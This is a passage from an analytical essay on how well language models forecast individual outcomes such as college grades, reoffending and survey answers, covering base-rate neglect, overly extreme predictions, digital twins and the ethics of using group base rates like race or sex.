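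Models can also recognise people whose outcomes are known. When the profiles omitted founders' names but kept other identifying details, o3 found 20.6% of the successes, compared with 7.0% when the profiles were anonymised. The fuller profiles also contained more information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more of the gain. Recognition could also inflate a model's score in a test on past applicants or prisoners if their cases were in the news.

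### College admissions and coursework

Past grades and admission tests are better cues than most interviews. In a validity study for the College Board, which owns the SAT, Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019) found that high-school grades correlated with first-year college grades at 0.53 and SAT scores at 0.51. The combined correlation was only 0.61 because grades and scores carry much of the same information. These figures include an upward adjustment for the narrow range of scores among admitted students.

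Essays are much weaker predictors. In *The Predictive Power of Personal Statements in Admissions*, Murphy, Klieger and colleagues (2009) combined earlier studies and found that ratings of personal statements had a correlation of little more than 0.1 with later grades. The statements did not improve predictions once grades and test scores were known. An essay rated 2 standard deviations above average should therefore raise a forecast of college grades by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and by less if the forecaster already has the applicant's grades.

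The largest study of language models in admissions examined decisions rather than forecasts. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 artificial applicants and had four small open models admit or reject them at 60 American colleges. The prompt gave either the college's exact acceptance rate or only a range, such as 30% to 50%.

For colleges in that range, Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% of applicants when given only the range and 33.3% when given the exact acceptance rate. Mistral admitted at least 40% of applicants even at colleges that accept fewer than 15%, and stating the exact rate made little difference. Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone, but its admission rates became reasonable when it had to explain its decisions.

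Some models therefore ignored a group rate that was in the prompt. But an admission rate doesn't measure the share of students who will do well, and admission decisions involve values as well as forecasts. For example, the models favoured applicants who qualified for a fee waiver over others with the same academic performance. Since the applicants were artificial, they had no college grades to compare with the models' decisions.

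In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) used data on 19,053 real students. GPT-4o mini compared pairs of students for whom a statistical model had predicted similar scores, and chose the one more likely to do better on an algebra exam. Its choices added some information to the students' background data and earlier test scores, but the gain in precision was equivalent to adding only 3% more students. The study tested whether GPT-4o mini could rank students, so it could not show whether its score predictions would have been too extreme.

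*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* did compare forecasts with outcomes, for steps in chemistry problems. GPT-4.1's average forecast of success was 69% with a short prompt and 83% with more context, but the students succeeded about 36% of the time. These are the overestimates of 33 and 47 percentage points mentioned earlier.

The extra context consisted of the problem, the student's earlier entries, feedback from the tutoring software and the part of the screen the student was using. More evidence about individuals can justify more varied forecasts, but it should not have raised the average forecast for the same set of steps.

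The errors in level alone made GPT-4.1's forecasts worse than hedging. Forecasting 36% for every step would have given a Brier score of 0.23, and forecasting 50% would have given 0.25. GPT-4.1's score must have been at least 0.34 with the short prompt and 0.45 with the long one.

Forecasts from separate runs correlated at about 0.77 and stayed too high, so repeating the question would not have solved the problem. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* suggests that models learn mostly from polished expert solutions and so underestimate how often beginners get stuck. The small open model WizardLM-2 overestimated success even more. The evidence is limited because the 630 steps came from just ten students.

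None of these studies scored forecasts of college grades made from real application files. How much an impressive essay would shift a model's forecast in that setting remains untested.

### Reoffending

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) cites reconviction rates of 18% to 55% across countries. Rearrest rates can be higher. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (2018) estimated that 68% of people released from state prisons in 30 states in 2005 had been arrested again within three years. The correct base rate therefore depends on the definition of reoffending and the period covered, so a forecast needs to state both.

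Neither people nor formulas predict reoffending very well. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used records of 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, nearly half of whom had reoffended within two years. People recruited online read a short description of each defendant and were right about 62% of the time on average. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, was right about 65% of the time, and a formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time. If half the defendants reoffend and half are predicted to, 67% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, similar to a moderately good interview.

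The participants in that experiment learned after each case whether they had been right. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with and without this feedback. For violent reoffending, which had a base rate of about 11%, participants without feedback were right about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for the risk tool. They made about 40 errors per 100 cases, and at least 29 of these were false alarms, because only about 11 people in 100 reoffended violently. Always predicting no violence would have matched the tool's accuracy. Judges and parole boards rarely get prompt feedback, so their situation is closer to that of the participants without it.

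*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) tested language models on survey records of 1,412 young Americans, with 27 facts about each person. Within three years, 28% had a new arrest. Among conventional statistical models, the highest AUC was 0.66 and the highest accuracy was 76%, slightly above the 72% from predicting no rearrest for everyone.

When asked for an immediate answer, GPT-4o mini was right in 48% of cases, o3-mini in 49%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 43% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 34%. Missed rearrests could account for at most about 28 errors per 100 people, so unless malformed answers explain the rest, these models must have predicted rearrest for many people who were not rearrested.

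When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to reason first, it switched to predicting "no" for everyone, with or without solved examples in the prompt, and its accuracy rose to 71%. Some small open models did slightly better than a constant "no", and the best reached 77%. But each model was tested on only 150 cases, so a five-point lead could easily be chance.

Chun and colleagues also had models act out a trial, with a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge who stated a confidence between 0% and 100%. The trials hardly improved on the best results from simple prompts, and the judge's confidence did not correlate with accuracy. The lawyers' arguments contained no new facts about the defendant, so they gave the judge no reason to make a more extreme forecast.

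Lowe and colleagues first asked a language model about each of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., and it predicted that none would be arrested again within four years. Answering "no" for everyone can be reasonable, because any forecast that puts the chance of another arrest below 50% would produce that answer.

They then asked GPT-4o mini which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend, again using pairs with similar risks according to a statistical model. The ranking did not significantly improve on predictions from the recorded facts. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on earlier arrests and convictions, which often predict reoffending elsewhere but did not in this group. Age was the best predictor, though a weak one. GPT-4o mini had apparently applied a plausible general rule without information on how weak a predictor criminal history was in this group.

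The 2025 study of text measures instead used language models to turn written exchanges between residents of low-security correctional facilities into numerical measures. It then used statistical methods to predict reoffending from those measures, which were strong predictors in a setting with few other useful cues. The statistical model estimates from past outcomes how much weight to give each measure, so the language model doesn't have to.

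None of these studies measured whether a model's probabilities of reoffending were well calibrated. They report accuracy, rankings or the value of text as a cue, so they don't show whether a model's 40% estimate should have been 30%.

### When the outcome is rare

Base-rate neglect does the most damage when the outcome is rare. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, illustrates this with COMPAS's warning that a defendant has a high risk of violence. In the Broward County data, COMPAS gave this warning for 39.6% of the people who reoffended violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The base rate of violent reoffending in those data was 17.3%, so the odds after the warning were

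(17.3 ÷ 82.7) × 4.3 = 0.90

which is a probability of 47%.

That base rate comes from a broad definition of violent reoffending. In most American jurisdictions, only 2% to 5% of defendants released before trial have a new arrest for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, the same warning gives

(3 ÷ 97) × 4.3 = 0.13

or a probability of 12%. Among 1,000 defendants, 30 would go on to have such an arrest. The warning would apply to about 12 of those 30 and to about 89 of the other 970, so about 89 of the 101 people with a warning would have no such arrest.

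The warning would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time at a 3% base rate. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of 2 to 6. Recalibrating the scores could correct a forecast from 47% to 12%, but it would not make the tool better at separating violent from non-violent defendants.

The strength of a cue can also vary between groups. In an invented example, Pollanen assumes two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but heavier policing leaves non-violent people in one group with more recorded risk factors. The same warning then has a likelihood ratio of 56.7 in the less policed group and 4.2 in the other, so the chance of violence after the warning is 64% in the first group and 11% in the second.

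Pollanen did not test language models, but in Li and Rui's experiment, models gave almost the same probability for a stereotypical description when the base rate changed from 25% to 75%. A model that treated a "high risk" warning this way might estimate 47% in both places, which is nearly four times the correct figure where violence is rare. A direct test would need only the same file and two stated base rates.

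### How predictable lives are

More data about a person does not necessarily make their future much more predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used survey data on American families, collected from a child's birth to age 9, to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entries only slightly outperformed a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, extended the test to 484 outcomes, including school suspensions, health, household income and drug selling. They started with over 15,000 features and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The median R² was 0.03, and the selected model did no better than predicting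 the average for 31% of outcomes.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. But more complex models seldom helped. At the median, the selected model's R² was only 0.01 higher than a single-feature regression's. Measures that combined several survey answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, probably because some of the noise cancelled out.

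These results don't set a firm upper limit on how accurate predictions can be. Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families for this analysis, few compared with the number of features, and they did not test language models or other recent methods. A language model could in principle use knowledge from outside the survey. Employers and parole boards may also forecast over shorter periods than the six years between the last survey data and the outcomes.

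For calibrated forecasts, R² is the square of the correlation with the outcome, so an R² of 0.03 means a correlation of about 0.17. If 28% of a group has the outcome, as in the rearrest data, calibrated forecasts with that correlation should have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Most people would then get a forecast between about 12% and 44%, even if each forecast drew on a file with thousands of facts.

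## Why predictions can be too uniform and too extreme at once

Researchers often report that language models' predictions of people's survey answers vary less than the real answers. This doesn't show that the models shrink their forecasts enough, let alone too much, because forecasts can vary less than outcomes and still vary far more than the evidence justifies. If a cue has a validity of 0.2, sound forecasts based on it have one-fifth of the outcomes' standard deviation. Forecasts with three-fifths of the outcomes' standard deviation would vary less than the real answers but three times as much as they should.

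### What the model is asked for

Someone who asks "How would this person answer?" may want the expected answer, which is the average among people about whom we know the same facts. They may instead want the most likely answer, or a random draw from the answers that such people give. The correct spread of predictions is different for each.

Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, and we know only which of two equally large towns each person lives in. The table shows the right responses for two such questions, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0.

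| Request | 45% say yes in one town, 55% in the other | 25% say yes in one town, 35% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 0.45 or 0.55 (standard deviation 0.05) | 0.25 or 0.35 (standard deviation 0.05) |
| Most likely answer | "No" in one town, "yes" in the other (0.50) | "No" for everyone (0) |
| Random draw | A mix of "yes" and "no" in each town (0.50) | A mix of "yes" and "no" in each town (0.46) |
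| Real answers | A mix of "yes" and "no" in each town (0.50) | A mix of "yes" and "no" in each town (0.46) |

The expected answers vary about a tenth as much as the real ones, because the correlation between town and answer is about 0.1. The most likely answers can vary as much as the real ones or not at all. For the first question, everyone in one town is predicted to give one answer and everyone in the other town a different one, although the towns differ only slightly. For the second, everyone in both towns is predicted to give the same answer, although the difference between the towns is just as large as for the first.

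Random draws vary as much as real answers, but they predict individuals poorly. If sound forecasts correlate with outcomes at *r*, random draws based on the same facts correlate at only *r*², which is about 0.01 here. Their average squared error is about twice that of predicting the average for everyone.

A pollster building an artificial sample of voters needs random draws, so too little variety is a fault there. A parole board or an employer, however, needs the expected outcome.

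### Life satisfaction in 66 countries

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six recent models on 93,901 participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Each model received a profile of a person, which included age, country, education, work, recent hardship and household position on a ten-step income scale. It then predicted how satisfied the person was with life, from 1 to 10.

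The table shows how much answers varied among people on the same income step and how much the average answer rose with each step.

| Source | Standard deviation within income groups | Reduction compared with people | Rise in satisfaction per income step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | – | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | 0.256 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.262 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | 0.284 |
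| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | 0.240 |

Reduced variety in the predictions does not prove that they are wrong. The prompt asked for the answer that the person "would most likely" give, and such answers need not vary as much as real ones. Powdthavee also fitted two conventional regression methods to the real answers, and the forecasts from those methods varied too little by the same standard.

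A narrow spread doesn't prove that a model shrinks its predictions correctly, either. If each prediction is a person's expected answer, the standard deviation of the predictions within an income group should equal the standard deviation of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two. GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions would need a correlation of 0.40 to justify their spread, and Gemini's would need 0.76.

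The earlier study *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of what accuracy is achievable. It fitted a linear regression to answers from the same survey, and the regression's forecasts missed by 1.37 points on average. If those errors were roughly bell-shaped, the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the answers. Judged against that correlation, Gemini's predictions probably vary too much. The other five models need correlations between 0.40 and 0.47 to justify how much their predictions vary, and they may or may not reach them.

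The income slopes are a better test, because sound shrinkage would not change them. A sound forecast for someone on the third income step starts from the average for that step, so the average forecast in each income group should equal the group's average answer, however little the forecasts vary within the group. In all six models' predictions, satisfaction rose with income 10% to 31% more steeply than in the real answers. On a straight line through the real answers, people on the highest step are about 1.95 points more satisfied than people on the lowest. In Qwen's predictions, the gap is about 2.56 points. The same predictions can therefore vary too little among people with equal incomes while differing too much between income groups.

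The evidence for steeper slopes is only moderate. The 95% confidence interval for the slope in people's own answers runs from 0.176 to 0.263 and includes every model's slope except Qwen's. The models' errors are not independent, since they all read the same profiles. A model that gave the most likely answer, as the prompt asked, would also not have to reproduce group averages.

One possible cause is that the models count the same evidence twice. In a follow-up with 2,000 of the profiles, Powdthavee changed only the income step, and Claude Sonnet 5's prediction rose by 0.154 points per step. The full slope was 0.262, which means much of it must come from facts that go with a high income, such as education and occupation. The experiment did not test whether Claude gave these overlapping cues too much combined weight.

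Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested four older models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) on 64,000 people. Those models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt to run their own lives, and too much to unemployment and poor health. The results for income differ from those for the newer models, perhaps partly because the older study held other facts about each person constant and the newer slopes do not. But both studies found that a model can give too much weight to some facts.

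The older models also flattened differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, although every profile named the country. This kind of uniformity is a fault because a country's average is a base rate, and a model that predicts nearly the same satisfaction for similar people in Mexico and Ethiopia neglects it.

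### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given a detailed record of one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1.

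The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was 0.197. Adding personal detail hardly reduced the size of the errors. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

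Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins' answers are overly "shrunk" toward what the model would say without any information about the person. They propose measuring progress by how closely the twins' standard deviation approaches the human one. This is a good measure for an artificial sample, but it is misleading for predictions about individuals. If the twins' answers had the same spread as the human answers and a correlation of 0.20 with them, they would exaggerate the expected differences between people fivefold.

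Another comparison in the study has the same weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those of the model that knew nothing about the person, and 0.252 away from the person's own. Peng and colleagues consider this a sign of too little individuality, but a sound forecast would also be closer to the general answer than to the person's own. With a correlation of 0.20 between forecasts and answers, a sound forecast typically lies 0.2 standard deviations from the group average and 0.98 from the person's actual answer.

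Their diagnosis is partly right about where the predictions are centred. A model's default answer differs from the human average, so moving a forecast toward that default does not correct it. On a typical outcome, the twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations.

The records may not support much stronger predictions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional algorithm, XGBoost, on the same records together with other people's answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. If those predictions were well calibrated, their spread would also be less than 0.29 times the spread of the actual answers.

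A different measure of error can make sound forecasts look worse than extreme ones. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, subtracted people's answers from their twins' answers and regressed these errors on the people's answers. The slope was always negative, meaning that the twins guessed too low for people with high answers and too high for people with low ones. They count slopes closer to zero as better performance. But if the twins' spread is *s* times the human one, this slope equals

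*r* × *s* − 1

Imperfect forecasts must be too low, on average, for the people whose outcomes are highest. With a correlation of 0.2, even sound forecasts have *s* = 0.2 and a slope of −0.96. Forecasts with the full human spread have a slope of −0.80, which looks better even though those forecasts are far too extreme.

Zhang and Ma also adjusted some twins' answers afterwards to match the distribution of human answers. This consistently lowered the correlation between the twins' and people's answers to individual questions. The adjustment added variety but no information about which people should score high or low.

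### When the average beats the model

The best evidence that these predictions are too extreme comes from comparing them with the group average. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed predictions for four datasets: Peng and colleagues' 19 studies; Twin-2K-500, the original survey of the same people; SocSci210, which combines 210 social science experiments; and a 2016 American election survey. The predictions came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on social science experiments, and GPT-3.

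Ahn, Mao and Lee compared each model's predictions with a simple baseline, the average of other people's answers to the same question. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The models' predictions contained some information about individuals. In the 19 studies, they accounted for 4.4% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average. When Ahn and colleagues compared the predictions for each person with the answers of someone else in the same study, this share fell to almost nothing. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, accounted for 2.2% to 3.4%, so they did no better than GPT-4.1.

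As with the overweighted cue in the prisoner example, predictions that contain real information can lose to a constant if they are too extreme. Their calibration slope follows from the correlation and the spread:

calibration slope = *r* ÷ *s*

With a correlation of 0.20 and a spread 0.63 times the human one, the slope is about 0.32, so a corrected forecast should keep about a third of each twin's distance from the average. If people average 60 on a question and a twin answers 80, the corrected forecast is about 66.

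This calculation is an illustration that neither study includes, and its two inputs cover slightly different sets of questions. The correlation is Peng and colleagues' average over 164 outcomes, with some randomness in the model's answers. The spread is Ahn and colleagues' median over 133 questions, with randomness at a minimum. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.232 at the minimum setting, which would raise the slope to 0.37.

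The same calculation works for each dataset in Ahn and colleagues' study. The correlations in the table are between predicted and actual differences from the average answer, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Dataset | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of group average | Correlation | Spread compared with people | Approximate calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
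| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The slopes are approximate because the spread is a median over questions, while the correlation pools all the questions. The correlations are also slightly too low because they include the models' errors about the average answer to each question. Removing those errors for the 19 twin studies raises the correlation to 0.24 and the slope to 0.38. All four slopes are still far below 1.

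The election survey shows most clearly that variety and accuracy are different. GPT-3's predictions varied almost exactly as much as people's answers, so a test of variety alone would not have detected a problem, but they were about three times too extreme as forecasts.

The slope also helps to explain why the average won. If the real answers have a variance of 1 and the forecasts are right on average, the expected squared error is

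1 − 2*rs* + *s*²

Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1. With *r* = 0.20 and a spread of *s* = 0.63, the error is 1.14. Reducing the spread to the correct value of 0.20 lowers the error to 0.96. Forecasts beat the average only if *s* is less than 2*r*, or equivalently, if the calibration slope is above one-half. The slope is below one-half in all four datasets.

The models also lost for reasons other than excess spread. GPT-4.1's average answer to a question in the 19 studies was typically 8.6 points too high or too low on a 100-point scale. The rival forecaster had other people's answers to the same questions, which the models did not see. An employer with records of past employees has a similar advantage over a model that reads only a CV. Ahn and colleagues mostly measured absolute rather than squared errors, so the formula explains the direction of the result but not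 its exact size.

The predictions were less accurate than simply predicting the average for everyone. Correct shrinkage would have made them more accurate, but with a correlation of 0.20, their squared error would be only 4% lower than the average's.

### How far the predictions could justifiably spread

Most of what the model missed was lasting differences between people, so noise in the survey answers alone doesn't explain the weak correlations. Ahn and colleagues could check this because, in Twin-2K-500, the same people answered 49 questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable between the two occasions.

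Most of these differences were also specific to particular questions. Only about a tenth of the stable variation came from some people giving higher answers in general. A description of someone's personality and background does little to predict the rest unless it bears on the question. The model's predictions of people's question-specific views accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about government policies but only 0.4% on 29 others, so its forecasts on each of those 29 should have been almost the same for everyone.

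People's earlier answers correlated at 0.61 with their later answers to the same questions, so sound forecasts based on the earlier answers would have 0.61 times the spread of people's actual later answers. GPT-4.1 mini's predictions had 0.58 times that spread. They varied about as much as if the model had seen each person's earlier answer to the same question, although its records did not include that answer.

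For comparison, Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression to the same records and gave it access to other people's answers. Its forecasts correlated with people's differences from the average at about 0.39 in Twin-2K-500 and 0.30 in the 19 studies. The language models' predictions varied more than even those correlations would justify. Greater variety also doesn't show that predictions capture more about individuals. Extra training raised the spread of predictions in the 19 studies to 93% of the spread in people's answers, but the predictions captured less about each person's particular views.

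### Exaggerated correlations between traits

Models also exaggerate how strongly people's traits correlate. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to a 20-item personality test and asked the models to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as anxiety, stress and resilience. They then calculated how strongly the traits correlated in the predictions and in people's real scores.

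Gemini 2.5 got the pattern right but made the correlations too strong. When Liu and colleagues regressed its correlations on the real ones, the slope was 1.42, so two traits with a real correlation of 0.30 would have a predicted correlation of about 0.43. The slope was above 1 for every language model they tested. Zhang and Ma similarly found that answers to individual questions were often more closely tied to the underlying trait in twins than in people.

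A correlation does not depend on spread, so this result is not evidence that the models' forecasts are too extreme. Suppose a forecaster predicts anxiety from a single score for emotional instability, and the two correlate at 0.3. The sound forecast is 0.3 times the instability score, in standard units. These forecasts vary very little, but they correlate perfectly with instability because they are based on nothing else. When a least-squares forecast uses several cues, each cue correlates more strongly with the forecasts than with the outcomes, by a factor of 1 ÷ *R*, where *R* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If *R* is 0.65, that factor is 1.54.

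An experiment by Liu and colleagues confirms that sound forecasts can have this property. They predicted the questionnaire scores with an ordinary linear regression and added random noise to its predictions. As the noise increased, the slope for the correlations fell from 1.55 to 1.12. Although the regression was fitted to real answers, its predictions exaggerated the correlations about as much as Gemini's did. Gemini's slope of 1.42 therefore doesn't prove that it shrinks its forecasts too little.

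Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out measurement noise. People misread questions, lose concentration and answer differently depending on their mood, which weakens the correlations between their scores. On a standard measure of reliability, where 1 means no random error, the models' answers averaged 0.87 and people's averaged 0.75. If two traits are each measured with a reliability of 0.75, the observed correlation is 0.75 times the true correlation. Correcting for this raises the human correlations by about a third, and Liu and colleagues found that the models' slopes then fell to around 1.

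Careless answering explains only a small part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues kept the 309 people who hadn't rushed, the correlations were only about 8% stronger than in the full sample. The correction for unreliability does not prove that models recover people's true traits, because predictions from a few shared cues would also produce strong correlations.

Even if the noise explanation is right, forecasts that are too extreme are still errors. Suppose emotional instability and anxiety correlate at 0.4 when measured without error, and both questionnaires have a reliability of 0.75. The observed scores then correlate at 0.3. Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on instability should be forecast to score 0.6 standard deviations above average on anxiety. A model that used the noise-free correlation would predict 0.8, and its calibration slope would be 0.75.

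The forecast is the same if the aim is to predict the person's true anxiety instead of the questionnaire score. The instability score is noisy, so the person's true instability is probably only 1.5 of those standard deviations above average, and 0.4 × 1.5 is again 0.6. Noise in the measured outcome makes a forecast less certain but does not change it, because the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

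Whether the models' questionnaire forecasts were too extreme depends on their spread. Gemini's predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's real scores, so they should vary a little over a third as much as those scores do. Exaggerated correlations between a model's judgments can still mislead anyone who asks it for several judgments of one person. If a manager has a model rate an applicant's diligence, calmness and resilience from the same CV, the three ratings may agree mainly because they rest on the same few facts.

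## Which base rate to use, and whether using it is fair

Everyone belongs to many groups with different base rates, and the difficulty of choosing which rate to use is called the reference-class problem. For some groups the choice is purely statistical, but using race or sex also raises moral and legal questions.

### One applicant, several groups

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past hires, 300 of whom performed well. A new applicant, Ana, has a relevant degree, is changing careers, and has a recommendation from a current employee. The employer could use these records to calculate five different base rates for Ana.

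| Reference class | Past hires | Performed well | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| People with a relevant degree | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Career changers | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Career changers with a relevant degree | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| The same, with a recommendation | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Calibration alone cannot determine which base rate to use. A forecaster who gives everyone 30% can be calibrated, and so can one who gives 40% to people with a degree and 20% to people without.

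The forecaster also cannot simply combine the rates for the two larger groups. Compared with all hires, the degree has a likelihood ratio of 1.56 and the career change 0.58. Multiplying them gives a forecast of 28%, but 40% of people with both performed well. Most career changers lack the degree, but those who have it do as well as anyone else with it.

The starting point doesn't change the forecast if the forecaster measures each further cue within the group they started from. Among career changers, the degree is 2.67 times as common in those who performed well as in the rest. That raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3, a probability of 40%. Among people with a degree, a career change has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the forecast stays at 40%. A forecaster who starts from the 20% rate for career changers and then marks Ana down for changing careers counts the same fact twice.

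The narrowest group fits Ana best but contains only four people. If its true rate were 40%, three or more of the four would still perform well about 18% of the time. A small group's record is a weak cue, so it needs shrinking toward the rate in the wider group:

estimate = (*n* × narrow rate + *k* × wider rate) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the size of the narrow group, and *k* is larger when such groups tend to have similar true rates. A *k* of 20 suits groups whose true rates typically lie about 11 percentage points from the wider rate of 40%. Ana's forecast is then (3 + 8) ÷ 24, or 46%. If 300 of 400 such people had performed well, her forecast would be 73%.

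The choice of population also matters. Cruz and colleagues named the population in the prompt because the same risk scores cannot in general be calibrated to different populations. If a manager pastes in a CV without naming the job, the country or the period, the model has to infer which population to use.

### The average of all applicants or the average of one sex

Shrinkage does not require using race or sex. In the earlier interview example, where performance averaged 70 points, every applicant who scored 2 standard deviations above average got a forecast of 76. Shrinking toward the common average leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged.

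Suppose that men average 71 points on the job and women 69, that both do equally well in interviews, and that the interview is equally valid for both. A forecaster who shrinks toward the average for each sex predicts 77 points for a man with that interview score and 75 for a woman with the same score. Each standard deviation of interview score moves the forecast by only 3 points, so a woman must outscore a man by two-thirds of a standard deviation to get the same forecast. If the interview's validity were 0.1 instead of 0.3, she would have to outscore him by 2 standard deviations.

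The weaker the evidence about individuals, the more a difference between groups affects who gets the higher forecast. Shrinking forecasts correctly exposes this problem, which overreacting to interviews hides.

In this example, using applicants' sex would reduce the average squared error by only about 1%. An employer who gives up that gain for the sake of fairness should shrink forecasts toward the average of all applicants, not toward 50%.

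Accuracy and equal treatment do not always conflict. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, note that a group's base rate can become irrelevant once other facts are known. Ana's career change is an example. Similarly, if men did better on the job only because more of them had the right degree, knowing an applicant's sex would not improve a prediction based on a CV that listed the degree.

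### The case for using every predictive base rate

The argument for using race and sex along with everything else has four premises:

1. Wrong forecasts harm people, so a decision-maker should make the most accurate forecast that the evidence allows.
2. A group's base rate is evidence if it still improves forecasts after the forecaster has used everything else known about the person.
3. Leaving out evidence makes forecasts less accurate on average.
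4. As evidence, race and sex are no different from age, a degree or a prior arrest, because all of them show how other people turned out.

The third premise is a mathematical result: extra information cannot raise the expected Brier score of forecasters who use their information correctly. *Differences That Make a Difference* supports part of the fourth premise. It argues that people constantly profile one another statistically and that this is not wrong in itself, but adds that even a statistically sound profile may be objectionable.

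The second premise often fails because the records are biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, analyse the COMPAS data and argue that rearrest records magnify racial disparities rather than reflect actual risk. They also find that common statistical models add to the bias in the data. They argue that a fairness constraint therefore need not make a tool worse at predicting crime, although the tool may score worse when tested against rearrests. But they acknowledge that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes, so nobody can directly measure how a constraint changes the accuracy of crime predictions.

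Defenders of base rates can reply that this is an objection to bad records. They can add that ignoring group membership may hurt a group's members. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk of reoffending.

The first premise is still open to dispute. People may be owed more than accuracy by a decision-maker, and the opposing arguments are attempts to identify what else they are owed.

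### The right to be treated as an individual

The best-known opposing argument is that people are entitled to be judged on who they are and what they have done. On this view, the base rate for a race or sex describes what other people have done, so a forecast that moves because of it penalizes one person for the conduct of others.

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) begins with a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Managers at the Dewey's lunch counter had told staff not to serve rowdy young gay customers, but the staff turned away anyone who looked queer. The protesters wanted Dewey's to judge customers by their behaviour. Beeghly argues that their complaint would still have been valid even if customers who looked queer had been rowdier on average.

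But a general rule against judging people by their group is too broad. Beeghly imagines a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who sees someone in a uniform and expects help. The child has judged a stranger by apparent group membership and has done nothing wrong. The rule would also forbid the employer from using the 30% base rate for all hires, because that rate describes other people just as much as a rate for women does.

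Philosophers have responded by changing what the right requires. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, an employer can consider an applicant's sex without violating the right, provided they also read the whole file.

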